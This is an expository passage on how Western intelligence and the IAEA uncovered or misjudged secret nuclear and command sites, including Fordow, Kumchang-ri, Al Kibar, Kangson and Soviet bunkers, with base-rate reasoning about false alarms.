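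A rough calculation with invented figures shows that the battery alone was weak evidence. Suppose there were 300 such tunnels, one of which hid an enrichment plant, and that the plant was 20 times as likely as any other tunnel to have its own battery. The chance that a tunnel with a battery was the plant would then be only about 6 percent. If an informant also named that tunnel, and such a report was 100 times as likely to be made about the real plant as about an ordinary tunnel, the chance would rise to about 87 percent. The size of that increase suggests why a good informant mattered so much.

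An informant seems to have revealed Fordow's nuclear purpose. In April 2008 a British intelligence official flew to Tel Aviv and told Israeli counterparts about a source with access to Iran's nuclear secrets, according to The Irish Times' *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Three Western security officials said the source had supplied the intelligence on Fordow. Before receiving it, Western agencies knew from satellite images that Iran was digging there but thought the site was a military store.

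The investigation identifies the source as Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defence minister whom Iran executed for spying in January 2023. His family denies that he was a spy, he said in a recording that his televised confessions were coerced, and Britain has never confirmed that he worked for it. The New York Times reported in 2019, before Akbari was named, that a British spy was behind the discovery. The evidence that a British human source existed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the source was Akbari.

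Other sources contributed. Jacquard mentioned the infiltration of Iranian computers, and TIME quoted an American official who credited "multiple sources". When the IAEA inspected Fordow, it found that the layout matched detailed design information several governments had already given the agency. That information about the plant's interior must have come from people, documents or computers.

American officials gave inconsistent accounts of when they became sure. At the White House briefing, one said that the government had information "from the very beginning" that Iran intended a secret centrifuge plant. But the U.S. government's prepared *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* dates high confidence to early 2009, as TIME's source did. The later date seems more reliable because it fits the reported debate over a decoy and the 2008 British briefing. An early report could have identified the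 site's purpose without convincing everyone.

### The announcement

President Obama learned of Fordow before he took office in January 2009. That summer, American, British and French agencies prepared a joint briefing for the IAEA. The governments had waited partly because a plant at an early stage of construction "could have multiple uses", a White House official said. They wanted to reveal it only when it was too far along for Iran to explain it away. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, gave the same reason on television (Gilmore, *Gates*, 2009). By waiting, they risked that Iran might finish the plant first.

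On 21 September 2009 Iran sent the IAEA a short letter announcing a new pilot enrichment plant, without saying where it was. American officials believed Iran had learned that the plant had been discovered. The United States, France and Britain briefed the agency within days, and on 25 September, in Pittsburgh, Barack Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown announced the discovery of the plant at Fordow.

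Inspectors reached Fordow on 26 October and found space for 16 cascades, or groups of connected centrifuges, totaling about 3,000 machines. No centrifuges had arrived, but the mounting pads and much of the pipework were in place, and a utilities building held transformers and water chillers, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). Since the plant had never run, analysts could not have used exhaust heat or regular uranium deliveries to identify it. Samples taken the next day contained a few particles of depleted uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010). Iran said the particles came from tanks that had been at Natanz, and they were similar to particles found there.

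### What the photographs of Fordow showed

After the announcement, the Institute began buying old images to find out when the work had started. In 2009, Brannan published the results in three short studies that together cover nearly ten years: *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* and *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*.

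| Date of image | What it showed |
|---|---|
| February 2000 | No tunnel entrances |
| 6 June 2004 | Two covered tunnel entrances and a spoil heap |
| 24 March 2005 | Little change |
| 30 January 2006 | Little change |
| 10 June 2006 | No visible construction |
| Mid-June 2007 | Building materials near the entrances and possible cement storage |
| January 2009 | Much more excavation and construction |
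| 27 September 2009 | Work continuing, with the new excavation and the original entrances covered |

The images show that work resumed between 10 June 2006 and mid-June 2007. Nobody had published an image from between those dates that could narrow the range. The IAEA, which had bought its own commercial images, said that construction ran between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006. If the IAEA and Brannan were both right, crews returned in the second half of 2006.

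### When did the enrichment plant begin?

Iran told the IAEA that Fordow was one of several shelters it had prepared in case of military attack. It said its Atomic Energy Organization received the site in the second half of 2007 and only then began building a back-up for Natanz. That date helped Iran's case because in March 2007 it had announced that it would no longer follow modified Code 3.1, which requires early notice of new plants. On Iran's reading, a plant begun after that did not need early notice. The IAEA replied that Iran could not abandon the rule on its own, and that failing to declare the plant until September 2009 was inconsistent with its obligations even if construction began when Iran said it did.

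Iranian officials also gave more than one date. Ali Akbar Salehi told reporters in September 2009 that his agency had taken over a military ammunition dump in 2008, according to IPS's *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009), a sceptical analysis by the journalist Gareth Porter. Porter also noted that American officials repeatedly refused to say when construction had started.

Brannan argued that the June 2007 image contradicted Iran's account, because the amount of material on the ground meant that work had begun weeks or months before the second half of the year. This is good evidence that work was under way, but weaker evidence that the site was an enrichment plant, since the cement and building materials could also have been for the general shelter Iran described. Brannan's images also could not show whether work had started before Iran's announcement in March 2007,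 because that date fell inside the one-year gap. The IAEA had more useful evidence on this point, because several governments had told it that design work on the plant began in 2006, when Iran accepted that the rule applied.

Brannan's images also did not show what the older tunnels were for. In 2009 he judged that they were probably an ordinary military facility that the Atomic Energy Organization had later taken over. The slow pace of the work and the entrances' resemblance to those at many other military sites supported this view. He also told IPS it was "technically possible" that the tunnels had belonged to the enrichment project from the start.

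Documents published ten years later support that possibility. Israel seized part of Iran's nuclear archive in early 2018. According to FDD's *Summary of Report* (2019), which describes work by the Institute, the archive contains a photograph of support buildings for a project called Al Ghadir. Analysts matched the photograph to Fordow and dated it to 2004 or earlier, and tunnel diagrams from the archive line up with the entrances there. Al Ghadir belonged to the Amad Plan, Iran's programme in the early 2000s to build five nuclear weapons. Construction began as early as 2002. The plant was meant to enrich Iran's uranium from about 3 percent to weapons grade.

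Iran says it designed Fordow only to produce low-enriched uranium. The archive reached the public through Israel, which had an interest in what it showed, and one of the main documents is an unsigned draft. The archive also contains nothing about the project after 2003, so the link between the Amad plant and the one inspectors entered in 2009 is partly inference. Still, the diagrams match the hillside, which is hard to explain if the tunnels began as an ammunition store.

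The pause in work at Fordow between 2004 and 2006 fits this history fairly well. Iran scaled back the Amad Plan in 2003 and announced a suspension of enrichment that November. It restarted enrichment tests at Natanz in February 2006, and work at Fordow resumed within the next sixteen months. The timing may be a coincidence, since a secret site did not have to follow a public suspension, but the suspension explains the pause at least as well as the idea that a military storage project had lost its urgency.

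According to FDD's summary, inspectors on the first visit also found Iranian workers in one of the two halls stripping out the pipework and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the machines. Iran said that it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium containers. Some inspectors suspected that the workers were converting a hall designed for weapons-grade uranium, which is kept in smaller containers to prevent an accidental chain reaction. The IAEA did not include these suspicions in its public report that November, and FDD acknowledges that not everyone accepts them.

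The number of centrifuges is another clue, though their output depends on what Iran would feed into them. If each IR-1 does slightly less than one separative work unit (SWU) a year, 3,000 of them do slightly less than 3,000 SWU. Making enough material for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, so the plant would need somewhat under two years. Starting with uranium already enriched to 3 percent roughly triples the output, to almost two bombs a year. That agrees with the archive, which puts the intended output at one or two. The United States estimated that Natanz would need 54,000 centrifuges to refuel a single power reactor regularly, eighteen times as many as Fordow would hold.

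Even this argument did not convince everyone in 2009. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, calculated that Fordow was too small to be useful for reactor fuel or for weapons, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009). The Institute replied that the plant could make up to twice as much weapons-grade uranium as the Federation thought. Both sides accepted the number of machines but disagreed about how Iran would use them, which no one could determine from that number or from photographs.

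An informant may not know everything either. According to FDD's summary, Western agencies apparently knew nothing of Al Ghadir until 2018. Their ignorance would be odd if Akbari was the British source, because he had worked closely with Ali Shamkhani, who was defence minister when officials drafted the transfer of enrichment work to his ministry. Akbari may not have known about the site, or governments may have known more than they published.

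### How long each site stayed secret

The dates are approximate, since governments still disclose little about what they knew.

| | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| First digging | 2000 or 2001 | About 2002 |
| Western governments became suspicious | About the end of 2001 | 2006 |
| They were confident of its purpose | By mid-2002 | 2008 to 2009 |
| Public exposure | August 2002 | September 2009 |
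| First visit by inspectors | February 2003 | October 2009 |
| Time from first digging to exposure | One to two years | About seven years |

The earlier date for digging at Natanz comes from the exiles and the later one from Iran Watch. For Fordow, the seven years include the long pause in work. The public learned of the plant two to three years after work resumed in 2006 or 2007, and American intelligence was watching for most of that time. Governments kept quiet about Fordow for about three years after they first became suspicious, compared with roughly eight months for Natanz.

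The table includes only sites that have been discovered, so the average delay for all secret sites could be longer. The IAEA made a similar point in November 2009, when it wrote that Fordow had reduced its confidence that Iran was building no other secret sites.

Outsiders had access to images of both sites well before they understood them. The 2004 and 2005 images of Fordow's entrances were on Google Earth. According to *New Satellite Imagery of Suspected Gas Centrifuge Site Near Qom, Iran* (2009), the Institute identified two possible locations on the day the three leaders named Qom and settled on the right one within two days. Exiles had warned of hidden tunnels much earlier. In *Statement by Alireza Jafarzadeh* (2005), Jafarzadeh said Iran was building them across the country to conceal nuclear and missile projects. But Iran had hundreds of military tunnels, so the warning gave analysts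 little idea which one to examine.

Two commercial satellite images from June 2007 show how much it helped to know where to look. The first, taken on 11 June, showed new roads climbing a mountain 2 km south of Natanz. Within a month, the Institute's *Iran should allow IAEA inspections of tunnel facility* (Albright and Brannan, 2007) reported a probable tunnel there. The second, taken about a week after the first, showed the building materials at Fordow, but the Institute did not publish it until November 2009.

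## False alarms and misses: North Korea's tunnels and Syria's reactor

Western governments were right to suspect Natanz and Fordow, but in 1998 American analysts were just as worried about a mountain in North Korea where inspectors found only empty tunnels. In Syria, the analysts nearly missed a nuclear reactor. They knew of a large building near the Euphrates for about a year without being able to tell that it held one.

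### What North Korea has buried

Nobody outside North Korea has an exact count of its underground facilities. A South Korean army major wrote that the United States put the number at 6,000 to 8,000, according to Stars and Stripes' *US has mapped North Korean underground escape facilities*. That figure is based largely on defectors' accounts and includes shelters under empty buildings. Other estimates run as high as 14,000, but they include civilian bomb shelters and covered bunkers. Even the lower range is hard to reconcile with the usual worldwide total of 10,000, because it would leave only a few thousand for all other countries combined. The two counts probably use different definitions.

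Much of North Korea's tunneling is for conventional forces. Near the South Korean border, crews keep long-range artillery in tunnels, roll the guns out to fire and pull them back in. North Korea also has underground air bases, according to Warrior Maven's *North Korea Has a Secret Weapon*, and Asia Times describes underground bases that store missiles and shelter leaders.

CSIS has used satellite images to describe several of the missile bases. Construction at Hoejung-ni, about 25 km from the Chinese border, began around 2003, and the base became operational in 2021, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea Expands Underground Missile Sites Placed Close to China*. The base can hold a regiment and has two underground storage facilities. Its location also protects it, because bombing it might cause damage in China and draw the Chinese army into a war.

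South Korea has found four infiltration tunnels under the Demilitarized Zone, the strip about 4 km wide between the two Koreas. As far as is publicly known, satellites found none of them. By the usual South Korean account, a patrol noticed steam rising from the ground in November 1974. The tunnel below ran about a kilometre into the South and could have carried up to 2,000 soldiers an hour. Soldiers heard underground explosions before drillers reached the second tunnel in 1975. A defector's report started the search for the third, which lasted about four years until an underground blast forced water up a borehole in 1978. Drillers reached the fourth in 1990. South Korea could put soldiers and drilling rigs directly above these tunnels, which it cannot do at sites deep inside North Korea.

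### Kumchang-ri

Kumchang-ri is in north-western North Korea, about 60 km from the Yongbyon nuclear complex according to coordinates in *Kumchangni*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists. American satellites photographed pipelines and tunnels there in 1989, according to *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, a profile from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Analysts grew more suspicious when they learned that the military construction crew that had built Yongbyon was also working at Kumchang-ri. Some judged from the amount of excavated soil that the site could hold a reactor or a reprocessing plant, and they interpreted the dams and pipeline as a cooling system.

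A secret reactor would have broken the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The suspicion reached the press in August 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* described a large digging operation in a mountainside. At the end of the month North Korea fired a three-stage missile over Japan, and Washington became much less willing to give it the benefit of the doubt.

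The intelligence agencies never agreed about the site. Joel Wit, the State Department official in charge of carrying out the 1994 deal, writes in *What I Learned Leading America's 1st Nuclear Inspection in North Korea* (2019) that the Defense Intelligence Agency was almost alone in finding the evidence damning, while the CIA and others thought it circumstantial. Some officials suspected that hard-liners were leaking the story to stop the oil shipments, according to Time's *More Nukes*, and Quinones made the same charge in *North Korea's Underground Construction*. Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea, had travelled widely there and seen how many ordinary things the country put underground. He wanted an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

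By November, officials speaking to reporters sounded certain. One said there was "no doubt" that the site was for a nuclear weapon, and another said intelligence agencies had "virtually eliminated" other explanations, according to Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 18 November, 1998* (1998). Nobody had seen a power grid being built near the site, and the first official reasoned that without electricity it could not be a food store, a munitions plant, a missile base or a chemical weapons plant. The official concluded that whatever went into it must generate its own power.

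The argument was weak even at the time. A food store needs hardly any power, and builders often connect a site to the grid late. Others were also drawing the same conclusion from the presence of wires, and wires can't be evidence of a reactor if their absence counts as evidence too. In October a South Korean opposition lawmaker, Kim Deog-ryong, had listed the installation of electric wiring among his proofs that the site was nuclear. When Americans visited, they found an electric substation there.

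The estimate of the site's size had a similar weakness. South Korean reports put the excavation at 400,000 cubic metres, enough for either a large graphite reactor or about 8 km of tunnel with the cross-section of those at Pickaxe Mountain. Shortly before Wit's team left for Asia, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts showed it a scale model of the North Korean mountain, with a removable peak and a cavern underneath containing a nuclear reactor. They had inferred the size of the underground space partly from the volume of the dirt piles.

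### What the inspectors found

North Korea first asked for $300 million to let Americans in, and the State Department "flatly rejected" paying. Talks in Pyongyang, Berlin and Geneva took almost six months. Under the agreement of 16 March 1999, North Korea dropped its demand for cash and received a pilot potato-growing project, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. The United States also kept sending large amounts of food, which it insisted was purely humanitarian.

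The team of 14, of whom Wit counts ten as inspectors, arrived at the site on 20 May and finished on the evening of 22 May. According to the State Department's account, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the Americans measured and videotaped every underground area of the main complex, walking back and forth by a route they chose. They found a large set of tunnels, nearly all still bare rock. The digging was almost complete, and they saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. Above ground they saw the substation and dams under construction.

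The visit was tense. The North Koreans had suspected that a laser device for measuring tunnels was a spying tool. One night soldiers mistook the beeping of a dying battery for a hidden transmitter. On the last day they caught an American intelligence analyst sketching wooden barracks, which were off limits under the rules, and held the whole team for hours. The Americans left their notebooks behind but kept the videotapes.

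On 25 June the United States announced that Kumchang-ri contained neither a plutonium reactor nor a reprocessing plant, finished or unfinished. The tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon, though North Korea could have adapted them with substantial work. A second team went in May 2000 and found the tunnels unchanged and still empty, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

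Satellites had recorded more vehicles and people at the site before the first visit, and sceptics suggested that North Korea had taken equipment away. Crews could have removed machines in that time, but they could not easily have removed the thick concrete that surrounds a reactor or changed the shape of the rooms. The State Department also said that the site had not reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would arrive.

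The tunnels' purpose is still unknown. North Korean officials said at first they were for storing food. NTI cites a defector who said they carried exhaust from an underground uranium mill about 30 km away. That is hard to believe, because even a duct with a cross-section of 10 square metres would have required digging out 300,000 cubic metres of rock over that distance, and the mill could have used a chimney instead. The account also reached South Korea second-hand, through a Chinese report of the defector's questioning.

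### What the error cost

NTI values the food that North Korea received after the inspection at about $300 million, the amount North Korea had first demanded in cash. But the United States had given 500,000 tons of food in 1998, during a famine, and gave 600,000 tons in 1999. If the United States would have given as much in 1999 as in 1998 without the inspection, then the inspection added at most about 100,000 tons, worth some $50 million at NTI's price.

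The political damage was probably greater. Congress threatened to stop paying for the 1994 accord, and the Clinton administration kept the funding only by agreeing to a review of its whole North Korea policy, led by the former defence secretary William Perry. For about ten months, American diplomats devoted much of their effort with Pyongyang to tunnels that turned out to be empty. Wit says that the Clinton administration had meant to inspect other suspicious sites as well, but that those visits never happened after George W. Bush took office. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which needs no reactor, and the accord collapsed.

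The inspection let the administration preserve the accord, and Perry was in Pyongyang within days of the team's departure. Without the visit, the Defense Intelligence Agency's model would have remained the best available account of the mountain.

### Ten sites among five thousand

Kumchang-ri was the kind of problem that sharper cameras would not solve. When very few tunnels contain what analysts are looking for, most alarms will be false, even with a good test. Suppose a country has 5,000 tunnels, 10 of which hold secret nuclear work, and a test catches 90% of the real sites but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. On average, the test would flag 9 real sites and about 250 harmless ones.

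| | Flagged | Passed over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels with nuclear work | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other tunnels | about 250 | about 4,740 | 4,990 |

The chance that a flagged tunnel is real is

9 ÷ (9 + 250) ≈ 3.5%.

For half the alarms to be real, the test would have to flag fewer than one in 500 harmless tunnels. No published method of reading satellite images comes close to that. Analysts could set a stricter standard, but they would miss more real sites. A test that caught half the real sites and flagged one in 1,000 harmless tunnels would give five true alarms and five false ones, and would miss five secret plants.

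A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. If analysts apply another test of the same quality to the 259 flagged tunnels, about 8 real sites and 12 harmless ones remain, so the chance that a tunnel flagged by both tests is real rises to about 40%. But the tests often make the same mistakes. If the second test also wrongly flags half of the 250 harmless tunnels, about 125 false alarms remain and the chance is only 6%.

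The evidence on Kumchang-ri largely overlapped. Big spoil heaps, army engineers, guards and waterworks go together at any large military project, so each sign added less to the case for a nuclear site than it seemed to. The crew had also built Yongbyon, which was more specific evidence, but an army has few experienced tunnellers and uses them for many jobs.

Inspection is a far better test than any image, but it is slow. Ten months passed between the first press reports on Kumchang-ri and the official verdict. At that rate, checking 259 tunnels one after another would take more than two centuries. Even with permission granted in advance, spending three days at each site would take over two years.

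### Al Kibar

American agencies found Syria's reactor by narrowing the search before they looked at images. Officials described the sequence in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). In 2001 the agencies acquired information about contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials, and by 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably nuclear. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria. Analysts then searched images of the region and noticed a large unidentified building under construction near Al Kibar.

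If leads like these narrow the candidates to 50 buildings, one of which is the real facility, the same imperfect test gives on average 0.9 true alarms and about 2.5 false ones. A flagged building then has a better than one in four chance of being the right one, which is enough to justify a close look but not an air strike.

Analysts could conclude little from their close look at the building. They went back through older images, but the only good ones showed it already complete on the outside. It had no large electrical supply, no heavy ventilation and, most important, no visible cooling system. One of the officials said it was hard to work out the building's purpose by looking at it.

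The Syrians deliberately disguised the reactor. After finishing the reactor hall, they put thin curtain walls and a light roof around it because its outline resembled that of the Yongbyon reactor, which analysts knew well. They also built it in a canyon and raised a bank of earth to block the view from the canyon floor. Instead of building a cooling tower, they piped water from the Euphrates to an underground tank and returned the hot water through a separate pipeline. From above, a pipe between a river and a building in the desert could easily pass for irrigation. At Kumchang-ri, analysts had made the reverse mistake, taking dams and a pipeline as signs of a reactor.

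In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken inside and outside the building at different stages of construction. They showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel before workers installed it, and the pattern of vertical tubes for control rods and fuel, which closely matched Yongbyon's. Officials would not say who had taken the pictures. Analysts checked them against satellite images by matching the windows, doors and holes in the walls, and traced one ventilation duct from a crawlspace inside to the window where it came out. A forger could have copied the outside of the building from satellite images but would have had to guess the inside.

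Israel bombed the building early on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Syrian crews then worked at night and under tarpaulins to clear the site, demolished what was left on 10 October, covered it with earth and built a new metal building. The demolition helped the analysts because it removed the light outer walls, and the heavy concrete structures that remained matched the layout in the photographs, including the reactor vessel and the shielded rooms for the heat exchangers.

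Syria denied the allegations, and President Bashar al-Assad called the place "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. For seven months outsiders had only the satellite pictures. Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008) responded to news of the interior photographs with "Well, finally, some evidence." BoE stands for "Box on the Euphrates", the building's nickname. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

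The photographs established what the building was, but not its purpose. American officials had high confidence that it was a reactor and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. They believed it was part of one because it was not set up to produce electricity and was poorly suited to research, but they had found no reprocessing plant in the region.

### Disguise instead of depth

The false walls at Al Kibar hid the reactor's shape about as well as a mountain would have, and they cost much less. Syria also avoided the spoil and the large, visible workforce of miners that come with tunneling. But the walls gave no protection against bombs, and Israel destroyed the reactor only months after the photographs reached Washington.

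A disguise works only if it is in place before anyone takes a good overhead image, and only while nobody inside talks or loses a photograph. Syria was lucky that no good image was taken too early, but photographs of the reactor got out. Syria also seems to have left the site without the fences and air-defence missiles that surround most sensitive projects, which made the building less conspicuous. At Fordow, by contrast, a missile battery first drew the CIA's attention.

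The disguise would probably have worked less well once the reactor was running. The Yongbyon reactor it resembled produces roughly 25 MW of heat, and removing that heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 600 litres a second. Anyone who already suspected the building could have looked for a warm patch where the pipeline entered the Euphrates. Centrifuges are easier to disguise because they give off little heat and need no special building. Racks of AI chips can also be housed in an ordinary industrial building, but they give off much more heat.

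### Kangson

The building at Kangson, near Pyongyang, has no false roof and no rock over it. *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site*, a 2018 article, brought it to public attention as a suspected centrifuge plant. The public evidence was that the building had a large hall suitable for centrifuges, stood in a guarded compound and gave off heat all year. If the hall held one floor of centrifuges based on Pakistani designs, it could produce about 20 percent more highly enriched uranium than the plant at Yongbyon.

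Jeffrey Lewis, who analysed the images, was more cautious than the headline. He said he could not tell whether Kangson was an enrichment plant, only that it had several of the right signs and "no obvious inconsistencies". Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, offered a plausible alternative on the 38 North website in 2020. He argued that Kangson looked more like a factory for making centrifuge parts than a plant for running centrifuges. A parts factory would also have a long hall, guards, deliveries and warm roofs.

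Analysts could not tell them apart by heat, because all of North Korea's known centrifuge plants together may need only about 2.5 MW. VERTIC, a London group that works on verifying treaties, estimates that the plants can produce about 90,900 separative work units a year, and the 2.5 MW figure assumes that each unit takes about 240 kWh. VERTIC's estimate appears in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). VERTIC thinks this capacity could yield about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for 15 bombs at 25 kg each.

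The IAEA's wording became firmer over two years. Its August report, *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), stated only that the Kangson complex "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the Yongbyon plant. The agency added that crews had built an annex between February and early April 2024, and that without access it could not confirm the purpose of any such site. In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un in a centrifuge hall, without giving its location. Two months later Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said the photographs were consistent with the main building at Kangson and its annex.

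By June 2025 Grossi was calling the site the "Kangson enrichment plant", in a statement that CSIS quotes, while 38 North still described it that month as a suspected enrichment plant. Grossi was comparing it with a new building at Yongbyon. CSIS found that crews had started that building in mid-December 2024 and largely finished its exterior by early June 2025. For a while the agency's reasoning was close to circular, because it suspected Kangson partly for resembling a plant at Yongbyon and suspected the new Yongbyon building for resembling Kangson.

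North Korea itself supplied evidence of a new enrichment plant when state media published pictures of Kim's 3 June 2026 visit there. The IAEA matched them with satellite images taken during construction of the new Yongbyon building and concluded that the building holds centrifuges on two floors, with room for up to 28 cascades, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). Financial News (2026) describes the plant as larger than either the older one at Yongbyon or the one at Kangson. Crews began another extension to the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September and finished the outside by late October.

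The IAEA now treats Kangson as a working enrichment plant. Its report of 28 August 2026 said there were indications that the annex had begun operating in January, about 21 months after crews finished the exterior. The agency still cannot check this, because its inspectors last worked in North Korea in 2009 and it relies on satellite images and open sources such as state media photographs. The doubters' case is much weaker than it was in 2020, but North Korea chose which photographs to publish, and no independent observer has been inside the building.

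North Korea is also believed to enrich uranium at Kusong, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Kusong is the county next to Kumchang-ri. No public evidence connects the suspected plant with the empty tunnels, which American inspectors last visited in May 2000.

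## Soviet and Russian command bunkers

By September 1966, American photo-interpreters had located four partly buried command sites in the forests around Moscow and measured the mounds of earth over them. In 1983, US intelligence concluded that two of the four, Chekhov and Sharapovo, were deeper and harder than it had thought. The Soviet Union built these sites and many others for continuity of command, meaning that enough leaders would survive a nuclear attack, and stay in touch with their forces, to govern and fight afterward. American analysts found the most important bunkers long before they could determine their purpose and condition.

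### Antennas and mounds

Soviet missile bases had backup radio stations in case an attack cut their cables. A typical station had a control building under a mound of earth, with high-frequency antennas in clearings around it. American photo interpreters had found such stations at about 97 percent of medium- and intermediate-range missile complexes and at half of intercontinental missile complexes. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Hardened Central Command Facilities Moskva Area, USSR* (1966), originally a top-secret report, describes how the interpreters then searched the Moscow area for the other end of the radio link.

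Most of these antennas send or receive best in particular directions, so the analysts could draw lines on a map from each one and see whether they crossed the missile fields. Lines from more than one group of antennas near Moscow did, so the analysts also looked for grids of short wires buried in shallow trenches beside the control buildings, a feature they had only just identified in the Soviet Union. Burial protected the antennas from blast, but the trenches were visible during construction and became one of the main ways to recognise a command station.

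The headquarters sites had larger mounds, with barracks beside them. Sharapovo, about 65 km south of Moscow, was the largest. It had six mounds, two of them 134 m across, about 155 buildings for housing, storage and utilities, a diesel power station and a rail spur. Chekhov, about 67 km south-south-west of the city, had four mounds.

The analysts could not tell which command used which site. They thought Perkhushkovo was the most likely headquarters for the rocket forces, because its large buildings were built at the same time as the new radio stations and it lay about midway between the main transmitting and receiving sites. Chekhov, Sharapovo and the fourth site, Chernoye, were older than the new network. An earlier report had linked Chernoye to air defence, which the analysts found plausible.

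The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense Alternate Headquarters/Command Facilities* lists 13 reserve civil defence command posts, two of them at national level, which analysts identified from imagery and other sources. In July 1980 satellites photographed a silo under construction beside the control bunker at Serpukhov, probably a national command post for the General Staff. The silo was the first that analysts had found at a command post of that level, according to the CIA's *New Command and Control Silo, Serpukhov, USSR*.

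### How deep and how large

A mound covers a building near the surface and does not reveal rooms mined far below it. The CIA's *Soviet Wartime Management* (1983), an interagency US memorandum, called Chekhov and Sharapovo "harder, deeper, and much less vulnerable than previously estimated". The Soviets had been expanding both sites for more than a decade and concealing the extent of the work. Crews at a guarded site with its own railway could have removed rock by train, but the memorandum's declassified text does not explain how they hid the work.

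Its drafters relied heavily on people who had served in the Soviet system. They could describe how the system was meant to work, which satellites could not photograph, but their knowledge became dated once they left. In March 1997 another CIA report again found that digging around Moscow appeared more extensive than previously assessed, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Russia Building New Underground Nuclear Command Posts*. The CIA report described an underground railway from President Yeltsin's residence outside the city to a leadership command centre.

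The usual public figures for the bunkers under Moscow come from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose *Russia Military Power* (2017) covers underground facilities. The NZ Herald quotes the agency's estimate that the bunkers are 200 to 300 m deep and can hold 10,000 people. Leaders could stay there or take special subway lines to deeper posts outside the city, and possibly to Vnukovo airport, 27 km south-west of the Kremlin. NTI identifies one bunker as Ramenki, next to Moscow State University, and says the line reportedly linking it to the Kremlin is popularly known as Metro-2.

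Crews would have to remove 160,000 cubic metres of rock to make rooms for 10,000 people, assuming four square metres of floor per person and a height of 4 m. That is about as much as they would remove for three kilometres of twin metro tunnels, each 6 m across. Moscow was extending its metro for much of the Cold War, so lorries full of spoil would not have seemed unusual.

Of the Moscow depths below, only that of the Tagansky command point is easy to check. The Moscow Times' *Underground Marvels* describes a visit to the bunker, which the state sold at auction and the new owner opened to tours. Visitors could hear metro trains passing overhead.

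| Site | Reported depth and size | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagansky command point | 60 m deep, 600 m of passages | The Moscow Times | Open to visitors |
| Leadership bunkers under Moscow | 200–300 m deep, room for 10,000 | Defense Intelligence Agency | An official estimate without published evidence |
| Secret lines to bunkers outside the city | Length unknown | Defense Intelligence Agency, NTI | Widely reported, but with no confirmed public map |
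| A bunker in Moscow built from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s | Up to 120 m deep, room for 120,000 | Time's *Moscow's Secret Plans* | One person's account |

The last capacity is hard to believe. The 1983 memorandum estimated the whole national-level wartime leadership at 17,000 people, so this bunker would have held seven times as many. Staff and families could account for some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

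By 1983, analysts had identified only a small part of what they thought existed. The identified sites would have cost at least 1.5 billion rubles to build and equip. Analysts estimated the cost of all such sites since the 1950s at 8 to 16 billion rubles, depending on whether each leadership group had one site or two. The known sites therefore made up about a tenth to a fifth of the estimated cost, and analysts extrapolated the rest from how many sites the Soviet system seemed to need.

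Some records are still closed. The Reagan Library's *Hostile Intelligence Threat* folder includes 13 pages from April 1986 on Soviet underground command posts, and archivists were still withholding those pages in 2016.

### Kosvinsky and Yamantau

The best-documented Russian bunker lies under Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals about 1,370 km east of Moscow. The Dossier Center, an independent Russian investigative group, found a photograph of a poster showing the history of the military unit that runs the bunker. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces whom the Dossier Center had quoted in its story, published a translation in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026).

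According to the poster, between 1975 and 1980 designers proposed a command post with "absolute" protection. In 1981 surveyors measured how well the mountain conducted electricity and reported that it had unusual "radio transparency". Construction of the bunker, Object 1335, began in 1982. It was to be a reserve central command post for the rocket forces.

The designers cared about conductivity because they wanted to put the antennas underground too. The granite above the bunker is commonly given as 300 m thick. By the skin-depth formula that surveyors use, a 10 kHz signal crossing that much rock keeps about 55% of its strength if the rock's resistivity is 10,000 ohm-metres, but only about 15% if it is 1,000. Waves of such low frequency carry data slowly, but fast enough for a short launch order. A bunker that can transmit through its own roof also has less need for the surface antennas that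 revealed the command sites of the 1960s.

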